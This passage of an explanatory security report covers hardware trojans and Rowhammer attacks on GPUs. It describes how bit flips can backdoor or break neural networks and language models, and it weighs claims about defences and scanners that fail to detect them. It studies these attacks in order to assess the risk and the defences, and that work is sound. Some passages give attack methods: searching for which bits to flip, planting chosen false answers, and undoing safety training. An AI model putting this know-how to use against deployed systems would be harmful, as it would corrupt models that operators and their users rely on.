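| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0 to 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 to 1.0 | 100% | 96.8% to 97.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 to 1.8 | 100% | 93.6% to 96.0% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.8 to 2.8 | 100% | 93.0% to 97.0% |

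The ranges cover the different networks and versions of the attack that Amgain and colleagues tried. On ordinary hardware, the altered models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of triggered images. A customer who had measured the clean model's accuracy could notice the loss of 2.8 points on ImageNet, but one who downloaded the altered model would have no earlier figure to compare it with.

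The team measured the circuit's overhead for each network, not for each image set. The circuit takes up about 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, whatever the network. On the accelerators for LeNet (the digit network) and ResNet-18, it added at most 0.06% to the area and 0.05% to the power. On the accelerator for VGG-16, a very compact design that already used little power, the three-neuron version added 0.10% to the area and 3.39% to the power. The figure of 0.01% in the paper's abstract is therefore close to a best case. All of these numbers come from design software that turns a circuit description into logic gates and estimates their area and power, not from a manufactured chip.

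### How model-level defences fared

Amgain and colleagues tested several kinds of defence against HAMLOCK and, for comparison, against DFBA, a recent backdoor that lies entirely in the weights. The comparison matters because some of these defences catch few attacks of any kind.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two methods that scan a model for a backdoor, never flagged HAMLOCK. But they didn't flag DFBA either, so this result is little evidence of a benefit from splitting the backdoor.

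IBD-PSC and TED examine a model's internal behaviour to detect images that carry a trigger. They scored between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA but only between 0.47 and 0.51 against HAMLOCK, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Under HAMLOCK, the software model still classifies triggered images correctly, so these methods find nothing unusual about them.

The team also tried two defences that need only inputs and outputs, STRIP and BBCaL. They simulated the complete system with its altered hardware, as a customer might test it after delivery, so the wrong answers appeared. Neither defence scored above 0.6. Both did little better against DFBA, so the low scores may reflect weak detectors more than a strong attack.

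Neither fine-tuning nor pruning (deleting neurons that seem to contribute little) removed the backdoor. After each, the one-neuron version still worked on every triggered image and the three-neuron version on at least 89.5%. Fine-tuning has nothing to correct because the model already gives the right answer. Before the pruning test, however, the team adjusted the one-neuron attack so that its neuron would not look inactive. Their claim that HAMLOCK evades defences without any adaptation is therefore a little too strong.

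They ran no hardware tests. They argue that test inputs would almost never set off the trigger by chance, and that normal variation between chips would hide such a small circuit. Variation may hide a 0.05% increase in power, but it is less obvious that it would hide a 3.39% increase, and calling the trojan undetectable goes further than their evidence.

### Later trojans and language models

Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, ran a simpler trojan on a physical FPGA board in September 2026. Their attacker tampers with FINN, an open-source tool that turns a quantised network into an FPGA design, so that it adds the trojan to the circuit for the network's last layer. The attacker doesn't need the model or its training data. A counter triggers the trojan either on every fifth inference or on the fifth and all later ones. The payload then raises or lowers one class's logit, or swaps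 the logits of two classes.

When the trojan raised the logit for class 3 on every image, the network always output 3, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%. When it raised the logit on every fifth image, accuracy was 76.20%, about what one would expect from losing a fifth of the answers. The mildest setting, lowering one class's logit on every fifth image, reduced accuracy on small photographs by only 0.90 points. The trojan increased the use of the FPGA's basic logic cells by up to 6.71% for the digit network and 2.50% for the larger photograph network.

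FINN's own check missed the trojan because it simulates a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. A plain accuracy test on the finished board would expose the more damaging settings immediately. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a much larger number. A trigger set to a million would probably not go off during most acceptance tests, so the attack, though crude, is fairly convincing evidence that a trigger does not have to depend on the input.

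There is less research on language-model accelerators. In *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, Das, Khan and colleagues (2026) identify the activation paths, internal connections and control logic of a typical accelerator as places for a trojan. They consider the control logic especially sensitive because it handles scheduling and quantisation, and a small error in one token can affect all the text that follows. The KV cache is another possible target, since it holds information from users' prompts. Their analysis is qualitative, and they did not build a trojan. As a partial defence, they propose leaving some critical logic out of the manufactured chip and loading it later into a small reconfigurable area, so that a foundry would have less of the design to exploit. This defence assumes that the reconfigurable area is trustworthy.

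Ahmed and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *IEEE Micro*, by Dharavath and colleagues, on trojans in accelerators for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to their summary, these trojans and a similar attack on another kind of accelerator cause severe accuracy loss with very little added hardware. Reducing a model's accuracy is very different from making a chatbot produce a chosen sentence. In principle, a logit payload would work on tokens much as it does on image classes. It would make a chosen token far more likely, and the model would continue from that token. None of the experiments described here measured this effect.

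Data-centre GPUs are a harder target for these designs. The Xilinx trojan finds a model's weights by memory address, but an inference engine may load them at a different address each time it starts. HAMLOCK needs particular neurons to be computed on particular circuits, but a GPU's software spreads the work over many identical units. Amgain and colleagues leave GPUs out of scope. They say that on custom accelerators that run many models, an attacker who controls the compiler could steer the chosen neurons to the altered circuits, but they did not test this. An operator who runs open-source software on rented GPUs does not give the chipmaker the same control over the compiler, so an attacker who had altered the chip would need another way to control the compiler.

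When a model gives a wrong answer on only one kind of GPU, an operator might suspect a hardware trojan, but a tampered model file can also be the cause. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the model and leaves the GPUs unaltered. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders and so round them slightly differently. For one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an NVIDIA A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. By moving the model's decision boundary very close to a chosen image, the attacker can make this tiny difference change the image's label from one GPU to another. The attack worked in at least 94% of attempts for almost every pair of GPUs.

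## Can another program on the same GPU corrupt a model in memory?

On some graphics cards, another program can corrupt a model in memory. Unlike someone planting a hardware trojan, an attacker who uses Rowhammer only has to run a program on the finished chip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card and used them to ruin image classifiers. Within about a year, researchers had used similar attacks to take over the host computer.

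To carry out any of these attacks, the attacker has to run their own code on the GPU. Nobody has shown that a customer who only sends prompts to a chatbot could do it, since the operator's kernels control how the GPU reads its memory. More likely attackers are someone with an ordinary account on a shared workstation, a customer renting time on a shared GPU, or anyone who gets a malicious program onto the machine.

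### How activating one row disturbs another

When the hardware activates a DRAM row, it copies the row into a buffer, and it must close that row before activating another in the same bank. Each activation and closing slightly disturbs the adjacent rows, and their cells lose charge a little faster than usual. A few activations do no harm because the next refresh restores the charge. If enough happen between two refreshes, a cell's charge drifts past the level that separates a 1 from a 0, and the next refresh writes back the wrong value.

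The aggressor is the row that the attacker activates, and the victim is the row that is damaged. The attacker never reads or writes the victim row. Ordinary memory protection does not detect the attack because it checks whether a program may use a given address, and the attacker's program uses only its own addresses.

The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. DDR3, an older type of computer memory, needed about 139,000, its successor DDR4 about 10,000, and one type of phone memory as few as 4,800. Most workstation and gaming cards use a different family called GDDR, and data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use stacked memory called HBM. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, Lin and colleagues found that the hardware refreshes each row about every 22 milliseconds. One bank can handle at most about 500,000 activations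 in that time.

Reaching that rate from a GPU program is difficult. The GPU keeps recently used data in on-chip caches, so repeated reads of one address normally don't reach the DRAM. NVIDIA also doesn't publish which addresses share a bank, so the researchers had to infer this from small differences in response time. GPU memory also responds slowly, and a single thread reached only about 100,000 activations per refresh period. But a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and several working together came close to the maximum.

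### Target row refresh, ECC and the IOMMU

Target row refresh, a defence inside the memory chips, looks for rows that receive many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate decoy rows, which crowd the aggressor out of the tracker. The decoys use up much of the budget of 500,000. A newer scheme, refresh management, holds back activity in a busy bank to give the chip time for extra refreshes. Hu, Brown and colleagues note in *GDDRHammer* that the GDDR6 and DDR5 standards both include it, but that earlier studies found CPUs with DDR5 memory not using it.

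ECC can repair some bit flips after they happen. A simple version stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000. After one flip, the memory might hold 1000, and a majority vote restores 0000. After two flips, it might hold 1100, which is a tie, so the hardware detects an error but can't correct it. After three flips, it might hold 1110, and the vote changes this to 1111, so the hardware returns the wrong bit without reporting an error. GPUs use a much more compact code with the same three outcomes.

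Turning on error-correcting code reduces the RTX A6000's available memory by 6.25% and its speed by up to 10%, according to the researchers' GPUHammer website. Many owners leave it off for that reason, and some cloud customers cannot choose whether it is on.

When the IOMMU is enabled, it protects the rest of the computer by limiting the GPU to the parts of main memory that the driver has opened to it. It does not protect model weights in the GPU's own memory. BIOS settings usually leave the IOMMU disabled, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

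### Eight flips in 2025

The GPUHammer experiment used one RTX A6000 with ECC turned off. Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks, which hold about half a gigabyte of the card's 48 GB, and found eight bit flips, each in a different row. Hu, Brown and their co-authors later wrote that this took roughly 30 hours.

With so few flips available, the attacker has to control which data they hit. The attacker's program first hammers its own memory to find which cells flip, then releases that memory, timing the release so that the victim's weights are stored there. Lin and colleagues assumed a time-sliced GPU, on which customers' programs take turns running while their data stays in memory together. One flip reduced the accuracy of five well-known image networks by 56% to 80%, because it changed the bit with the greatest effect on a weight's size. As with the toy road-sign reader, an accuracy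 test on the running system would reveal damage this large at once.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising owners to switch on ECC. The advice covered workstation and data-centre products from Volta, released in 2017, to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. AMD also pointed to ECC on its GDDR6 cards in its notice *GPUHammer*. This advice was sound at the time because every flip seen on a GPU had been a single-bit flip, which ECC corrects.

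### Page tables as the target

The next attacks targeted page tables instead of weights. Each program uses its own set of virtual addresses, and a page table lists which physical block of memory, or page, each address refers to. The page table keeps one program out of another's data. GPUs store their page tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can reach them.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 5, or 0101 in binary. Flipping the first bit changes this to 1101, or page 13. If page 13 holds another part of the attacker's page table, the attacker can edit that part like any other data and point its entries to any page on the card, gaining access to everything in GPU memory. Most of the work is done beforehand, in getting one page table to where the bit will flip and another to where the changed entry will point.

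By April 2026, three groups had published attacks of this kind. The GDDRHammer team, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Georgia Tech and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, found more bit flips by working out which memory rows are physically adjacent, hammering each victim row from both sides, and attacking several banks at once. They averaged 129 flips per bank on an RTX A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer. They then tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and later Ada generations and found that nearly all of the RTX A6000s were vulnerable. This survey is the best evidence that the original result was not limited to a single card.

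An entry in a GPU page table also records whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the CPU's. Hu and colleagues changed this field, which let an ordinary user's GPU program read and write all of the CPU's memory. They assumed ECC was off, as it is by default on GDDR6 cards. The attack also needs the IOMMU to be off.

GeForge achieved the same result through the page directory, a higher-level table that points to page tables. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026) reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on an RTX A6000 (which it calls the RTX 6000). On the RTX 3060, the attack gave the attacker a root shell, a command line with full control of the host computer. Like GDDRHammer, GeForge works only when the IOMMU is off.

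The third attack gets past the IOMMU. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it on an RTX A6000 with ECC off and the IOMMU on. The IOMMU must still let the GPU write to a few areas of main memory to communicate with its driver. The attackers corrupted data in those areas that the driver uses without checking. This made the driver, which runs with the privileges of the operating system, write outside its own buffers, which led to a root shell. The IOMMU did not stop the attack because every write by the GPU went to a permitted area.

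GPUBreach also demonstrates attacks that stay within the GPU. On a card shared in time slices, the attacker stole secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The attacker also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. Changing a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that many models use for matrix multiplication, cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

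ECC would still have stopped all three attacks in practice. Sims reported in the spring, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that ECC could only slow such attacks, and Hu and colleagues argued similarly from earlier work on CPUs. For GPUs, this was a prediction that came true in August.

### GPUThor and error correction

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) aimed to cause so many flips that some would fall close enough together to defeat ECC. Earlier attacks activated the aggressor no more often than each decoy, or at most about twice as often. By the team's figures, an aggressor in the original attack received about 17,000 activations per refresh period, enough to flip only the very weakest cells, which needed between 12,300 and 15,800 on the team's cards.

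The GPU merges many repeated requests for the same row into one activation, but the team found a way to avoid this. They also found that target row refresh acts much less often than researchers had assumed, which allowed more aggressor activations between decoys. Together, these findings raised the number of aggressor activations to as many as 110,000.

They tested four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank, using both the old method and the new one.

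| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |

The published claim of 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks is based on comparing the A5000, the worst-affected of the four cards, with earlier results on an A6000. It also uses a figure of 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while Hu and colleagues report 129. The side-by-side tests in the table are a fairer comparison and show increases of 143 to 2,602 times. The A5000's rate is not far below the roughly 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the best-known CPU attack has produced on DDR4.

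With ECC off, more bit flips mainly make the attack faster. On the A6000, finding a usable flip and corrupting a page table took 21.9 hours with the old method and 1.1 minutes with the new one.

The double flips matter more, because ECC cannot correct them. NVIDIA doesn't disclose its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the A6000's behaviour that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one extra byte. The A5000 also had two triple flips, each within 16 bytes, which ECC could "correct" to a wrong value.

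These counts show which errors would have defeated ECC if it had been on. The team could test this directly only on the A6000, which was in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider that owned the other cards didn't let users enable ECC. With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one silent corruption.

Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. With roughly one error an hour and about 20 minutes per recovery, the team estimates that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service about 23% of the time. The card replaces the damaged row with a spare after each error, but each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error came within 18 hours, and the A6000 then marked itself as faulty. The researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

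Both kinds of error can also lead to root access. In the simpler case, silent corruption, ECC treated three flipped bits as a single-bit error, flipped a fourth bit while trying to correct it, and let the program continue. The attack then used the GPUBreach method to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

An attacker has much less time when the error is detected, because the card stops the running programs in about ten milliseconds. Until then, the programs can still use the corrupted page table. That was long enough for the attacker's process to gain root privileges, which it kept after the GPU crashed. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places that would allow this attack.

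Preparing the ECC-on attack took about four days, and carrying it out took less than two minutes. Bypassing both defences depends on one silent corruption, found in a search of about 1% of one card's memory. That card probably has more such places, since the number of ordinary bit flips varied fairly little from bank to bank, but a single event gives little basis for estimating how many.

### What the press reported, and what NVIDIA changed

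Some of the coverage overstated the result. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the team showed this only on the A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports this correctly. The Next Web also attributes the 387 double flips to cards with ECC on, but they come from the tests with ECC off. Both The Next Web and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* give a crash rate of one reset every two hours, half the rate that Lin and colleagues measured.

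The GPUThor team told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026 and published on 25 August. Its code is not public yet. Both outlets report that it will be released on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where the team will present the work. Code for GPUBreach and GDDRHammer is already available, so the delay withholds the stronger hammering method but not the steps that follow it.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarised it for the institutions that run its machines. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer considers it sufficient on its own. It now tells owners to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. The problem has no CVE number, the usual identifier for a security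 flaw, and a driver update alone does not fix it.

According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. GPUBreach and the silent-corruption version of GPUThor both reached root with the IOMMU on, so "block" is too strong as a general claim. "Limit" seems fair, because with the IOMMU on, the attacker needs a rare silent corruption instead of one of the more common detected errors.

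GPUThor suggests that administrators watch for bursts of corrected errors, which are a reasonable sign of hammering. However, it also reports that the error counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors. Silent corruption never causes a row to be replaced, so it would not appear in the record of replaced rows either. For a lasting fix, the paper proposes future hardware with stronger error correction or memory that counts the activations of every row.

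### What the attacker gains beyond the model

GPUHammer fits the earlier comparison of attacks as an ordinary bit flip in w_H, the copy of the weights in memory. The cuBLAS attack fits less well because the weights are correct on disk and in GPU memory. The fault is in the code that multiplies them, so it affects every model that uses that copy of the library. GPUHammer called for models that tolerate flipped weights, but that doesn't help against the cuBLAS attack, which changes no weights.

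An attacker with root access no longer needs to corrupt the model in memory. They can copy it, replace the file, read customers' prompts or install a program that survives a restart. They can also make a program that hashes the model file on that machine report the expected value, so a matching hash proves little. To recover, the operator has to rebuild the machine, replace any passwords and keys stored on it, and check which other systems it could reach, rather than just reload the weights.

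The later attacks matter to anyone who runs a model because many of the affected cards run models, although the attacks would work just as well on a video editor's workstation. An intruder who wants root access may find an ordinary software bug easier to use. But a software bug usually gets a patch, while an A6000 with weak memory cells will have them for as long as the card is in use.

### What each attack assumes about sharing

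| Attack | Card | ECC | IOMMU | Another user needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | No effect | Yes, with a model in the same memory bank | Ruined accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | No | Access to all CPU memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Off | Off | No | Root shell |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Only to steal or alter that user's data | Root shell |
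| GPUThor, silent corruption | RTX A6000 | On | On | No | Root access |
| GPUThor, detected error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | No | Root access |

Only GPUHammer depends entirely on another tenant sharing the GPU. A program with ordinary user privileges can carry out the other attacks, so a company that never shares its GPUs is still exposed if an employee runs a malicious package.

Sharing a card can also make the attack harder. The version of GPUThor that works with ECC on relies on predicting where the GPU will place page tables. Lin and colleagues assumed a card with no other users, where placement is regular, and they haven't shown that the attack works while other customers' programs are allocating and freeing memory. Crashing the card is easier, and on these GPUs one uncorrectable error ends every customer's job.

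Virtualisation does not prevent Rowhammer, since the flips on the A4000, A4500 and A5000 all happened inside rented virtual machines. But nobody has reported an attack that crosses from one cloud customer's virtual machine into another's. GPUBreach leaves out vGPU and Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's two ways of dividing a card between customers, because they are mainly features of server cards with HBM. When a customer rents a whole card inside a virtual machine, the driver usually runs in that machine too, so an attack on the driver would probably give the customer root access to a system they already control.

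### Which cards have resisted so far

GPUThor produced no flips on the A30 (a data-centre card with HBM2), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) or any of the Ada cards with GDDR6, though the team hammered one gigabyte of memory on each. They say the attack worked on every GDDR6 card they tested from one branch of the Ampere family, but their appendix lists two such cards with no flips, the A10 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080. So a card's generation and memory type aren't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the resistant cards may have a different form of target row refresh, or use refresh management, but they have not confirmed either explanation.

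No one has reported bit flips caused by a program running on a GPU with HBM. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because large inference services depend on data-centre cards that use HBM. HBM is not immune in principle, since researchers who connected HBM2 chips to special test equipment found flips after about 20,000 activations, roughly the same range as the vulnerable GDDR6. The GPUHammer website lists the H100 (HBM3) and the RTX 5090 (GDDR7) as currently unaffected, but that statement predates the stronger attack. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the researchers' list of tested cards includes none with GDDR7.

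The Next Web repeats a report that root access may still be possible on the A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, but Lin and colleagues make only a conditional argument. The A100 and later server cards can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes crashes less damaging. However, their error correction is of the same general strength, so it could still wrongly repair a triple flip and let the corrupted data through. The attack would require a triple flip on an A100, and so far nobody has reported even a single flip on one.

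Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction, which will slow an attacker's search for weak memory cells by hiding isolated bit flips. DDR5 computer memory has a similar feature, but researchers have since overcome it with Rowhammer.

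## How much harm can a few flipped bits do to a model?

In simulations, millions of random bit flips usually left a quantised language model working, while a single well-chosen flip could make the model useless. The harm depends on which bit of a number changes and how much that number affects the model's output. An attacker who uses Rowhammer also needs to find a weak memory cell in the right place, and most of the studies leave out this step.

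### What one flip does to a number

FP16 is a 16-bit version of the 32-bit floating-point format, with five exponent bits instead of eight and ten bits for precision instead of 23. The exponent bits store the power of two plus 15, so for 0.5, or 2⁻¹, they are 01110 (14). Flipping the first of these bits gives 11110 (30), which changes the number to 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

In a signed 8-bit integer (INT8), the first bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5, or −123.

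| Format | Value before | Bit that flips | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | Last precision bit | About 0.5005 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | First exponent bit | 32,768 |
| INT8 | 5 | Last bit | 4 |
| INT8 | 5 | First bit | −123 |

With a scale of 0.01, the change in the last row takes a weight from 0.05 to −1.23. That is a large error, but no flip in the stored integer could take this weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27. The largest weight in a group sets the scale, so a flip can move a weight by only about the size of that largest weight. Floating point has no such limit. In BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits that many language models use, flipping the first exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can make later calculations overflow.

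*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested floating-point and 8-bit versions of ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight made the floating-point version stop working. In the 8-bit version, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Quantised models still contain some floating-point numbers. The scales are usually floating-point, and a flip in one of them changes every weight in its group. The popular quantisation library bitsandbytes also leaves small sets of parameters, such as offsets and normalisation weights, in 16-bit form.

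### How researchers find the bits that matter

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and the gradient of a weight says how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. Multiplying the two gives a first estimate of a flip's effect:

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

Suppose a weight has a gradient of 2 and a scale of 0.01. Flipping its first bit changes the weight by 1.28, so the loss should change by about 2.56. Flipping the last bit changes the weight by 0.01 and the loss by about 0.02. A flip can raise or lower the weight depending on the bit's current value, so the attacker also has to check that the change increases the loss.

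The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and flipping the first bit is a large one. Rakin and colleagues therefore used gradients to select candidate bits, then tested them on a copy of the model. Their progressive bit search flips the top-ranked bit in one layer, measures the loss on a sample of images, restores the bit and moves to the next layer. After testing every layer, it keeps the flip that increased the loss most. It then recalculates the gradients and repeats the search, because each flip changes which bits matter most.

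By flipping 13 of 93 million bits, the search reduced the 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy from almost 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. For the larger ResNet-50, 11 flips were enough. In smaller networks, the number of flips needed did not clearly depend on whether each weight was stored with four, six or eight bits, so quantisation protects far better against random flips than against chosen ones. The attacker needed the weights and 256 sample images, but not the training data.

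The damage can also depend on where in the network the flips occur. On VGG-16, an older image network, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on ten categories to about 10%, no better than guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Errors in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones, although Rakin and colleagues found that the flips were spread more evenly in ResNets.

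Language models are also vulnerable to bit flips in weights that multiply unusually large activations. A layer multiplies each weight by an activation, so an error in the weight grows with that activation. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) traced several failures of a small language model, OPT-125M, to weights that all multiplied the same activation. That activation reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip therefore does roughly 30 times as much immediate damage in one of those weights as in a weight that multiplies a neighbouring activation.

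Random bit flips rarely change a critical weight enough to break a model. Liu and Chen flipped each bit of the main weights in Qwen2.5-7B with a probability of 0.03%, or about 15.7 million flips per trial. The model failed, defined as a perplexity above 100, in 3.4% of 1,000 trials. Llama-2-7B failed in 0.1%. When they instead chose the bits with progressive bit search, all eight undefended models they tested failed after 2 to 18 flips.

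*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same contrast on a physical robot that had to put a block in a bowl. The researchers simulated 100 bit flips by editing the weights of the robot's model in software. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original weights, 16 of 20 with random flips and none with chosen flips. The difference between 14 and 16 is well within chance.

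### One flip that breaks a language model

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for single bit flips that would ruin a language model without producing suspiciously large weights. They allowed a flip only if the new value stayed between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, for example, a flip can change 0.5 to −0.5 but not to 32,768. They scored each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest permitted change, then tested each of the 100 highest-scoring candidates. For Qwen3-14B, this took about 18 minutes on one A100 GPU.

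The tests covered seven models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In BF16, one flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. When the attack could flip only the 8-bit integers in quantised models, one flip pushed accuracy below guessing in 11 of 14 cases. Gemma3-12B was the hardest to break, needing five flips on one test and seven on the other. When the attack could also flip the floating-point numbers left in the quantised models, one flip was enough in every case.

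Guessing would give 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, so these scores are worse than random, though people sometimes describe them as near-random. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer gives usable answers. An operator would probably notice this quickly, even though the altered weight looks ordinary.

The published figures are the best of three runs, each scored on 100 examples, so the typical result may be weaker. Still, between eight and 53 of the 100 candidate bits for each BF16 model could, when flipped alone, push MMLU accuracy below guessing. An earlier study made 500 flips in a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model and left its SST-2 accuracy at 94%, but it flipped only sign bits. A single flip found with the newer method reduced the same model's accuracy to zero.

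### Wrong answers in readable text

*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to make the damage look like ordinary model error. An attack that only maximises the loss tends to produce gibberish, because it makes all sensible words less likely. The *SilentStriker* search for bits to flip instead minimises the squared total probability of the important words in the correct answer, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas", plus the perplexity of the output, to keep the text readable. The search needed only two sample questions.

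The attack flipped 50 bits in 8-bit models and 100 in 4-bit ones. The 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the model's text at 66.0 out of 100 before the attack and 63.0 after. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which many people would take for a normal mistake.

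The results for trivia questions, also with 50 flips in 8-bit models, are less flattering.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Naturalness before | Naturalness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 12.6% | 73.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2% | 10.8% | 82.0 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.7% | 4.4% | 90.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 8.9% | 84.4 | 75.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.5% | 6.2% | 89.7 | 63.4 |

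The judge was told to be very lenient, and a score between 60 and 80 could mean awkward or even meaningless text, as long as some words made sense together. "Readable" therefore describes several of these models more fairly than "fluent". When asked for the boiling point of water, the damaged Llama replied that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. A customer might tolerate one such reply, but probably not many.

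### Planting a particular answer

After their work on SBFA, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) aimed in *TFL* to make a model give a chosen false answer to each of two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the highest mountain. Their search favours flips that make the false answer more likely and penalises flips that harm the model's performance on unrelated text or exam questions.

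An attack that flipped bits only in the output layer needed four flips in INT8 and three in BF16 to make Qwen3-8B give the false answers "William Henry Harrison" and "Mount Chimborazo". It needed seven in either format for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and 13 or 14 for Llama-3.1-8B. These answers were already fairly plausible under the model. Making Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" instead took 32 flips and did more damage elsewhere, so planting an arbitrary statement evidently takes far more flips than planting a plausible mistake.

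Guo and colleagues say that unrelated abilities suffer little, but their main results don't include scores from before the attack. Other figures in the paper suggest a real loss. Qwen3-8B scored 62% on trivia questions when they planted only the mountain answer, but 49% when they planted only the president one. Its maths scores barely differed. They also report no tests with reworded questions, so it is unclear how reliably a customer who phrased the question differently would get the false answer.

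Guo and colleagues also cite an attack called PrisonBreak, which showed that a few flips can undo a model's safety training.

### From simulated flips to real memory

SBFA and SilentStriker made all their flips in software. This is a sensible way to measure how fragile a model is, but it assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. With Rowhammer, an attacker can flip only the memory cells that happen to be weak, and each weak cell tends to flip in only one direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

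*DeepHammer* (2020) limits its search to bits that the attacker can flip on the target machine. After mapping the machine's weak memory cells, the attacker can influence which physical page holds a given part of the model but cannot move a bit within its page. The search therefore considers a bit only if some available page has a weak cell at the same position that flips in the needed direction.

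The chance of flipping a particular bit depends heavily on the number of weak cells. For TFL, Guo and colleagues mapped 5.49 million of them on an old desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory. Almost half flipped from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0. An ordinary 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bits, so if the weak cells were spread evenly, around 84 pages would have one in the right position, flipping in the right direction, for any bit the attacker wanted to flip. With only the eight weak cells that GPUHammer found, the chance that at least one would suit a particular bit is about one in 8,000, and lower still if the GPU uses larger pages. The many thousands of flips in the GPUThor experiments would greatly improve those odds.

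GPUHammer still ruined image networks because it could flip the top exponent bit of almost any floating-point weight. That bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so the attacker needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 and holds the top exponent bit, which is one of 16 bits in each weight. An SBFA-style attack on a model with 50 critical bits can target any of the 50, but each is at a specific location. TFL needs to flip several specific bits together.

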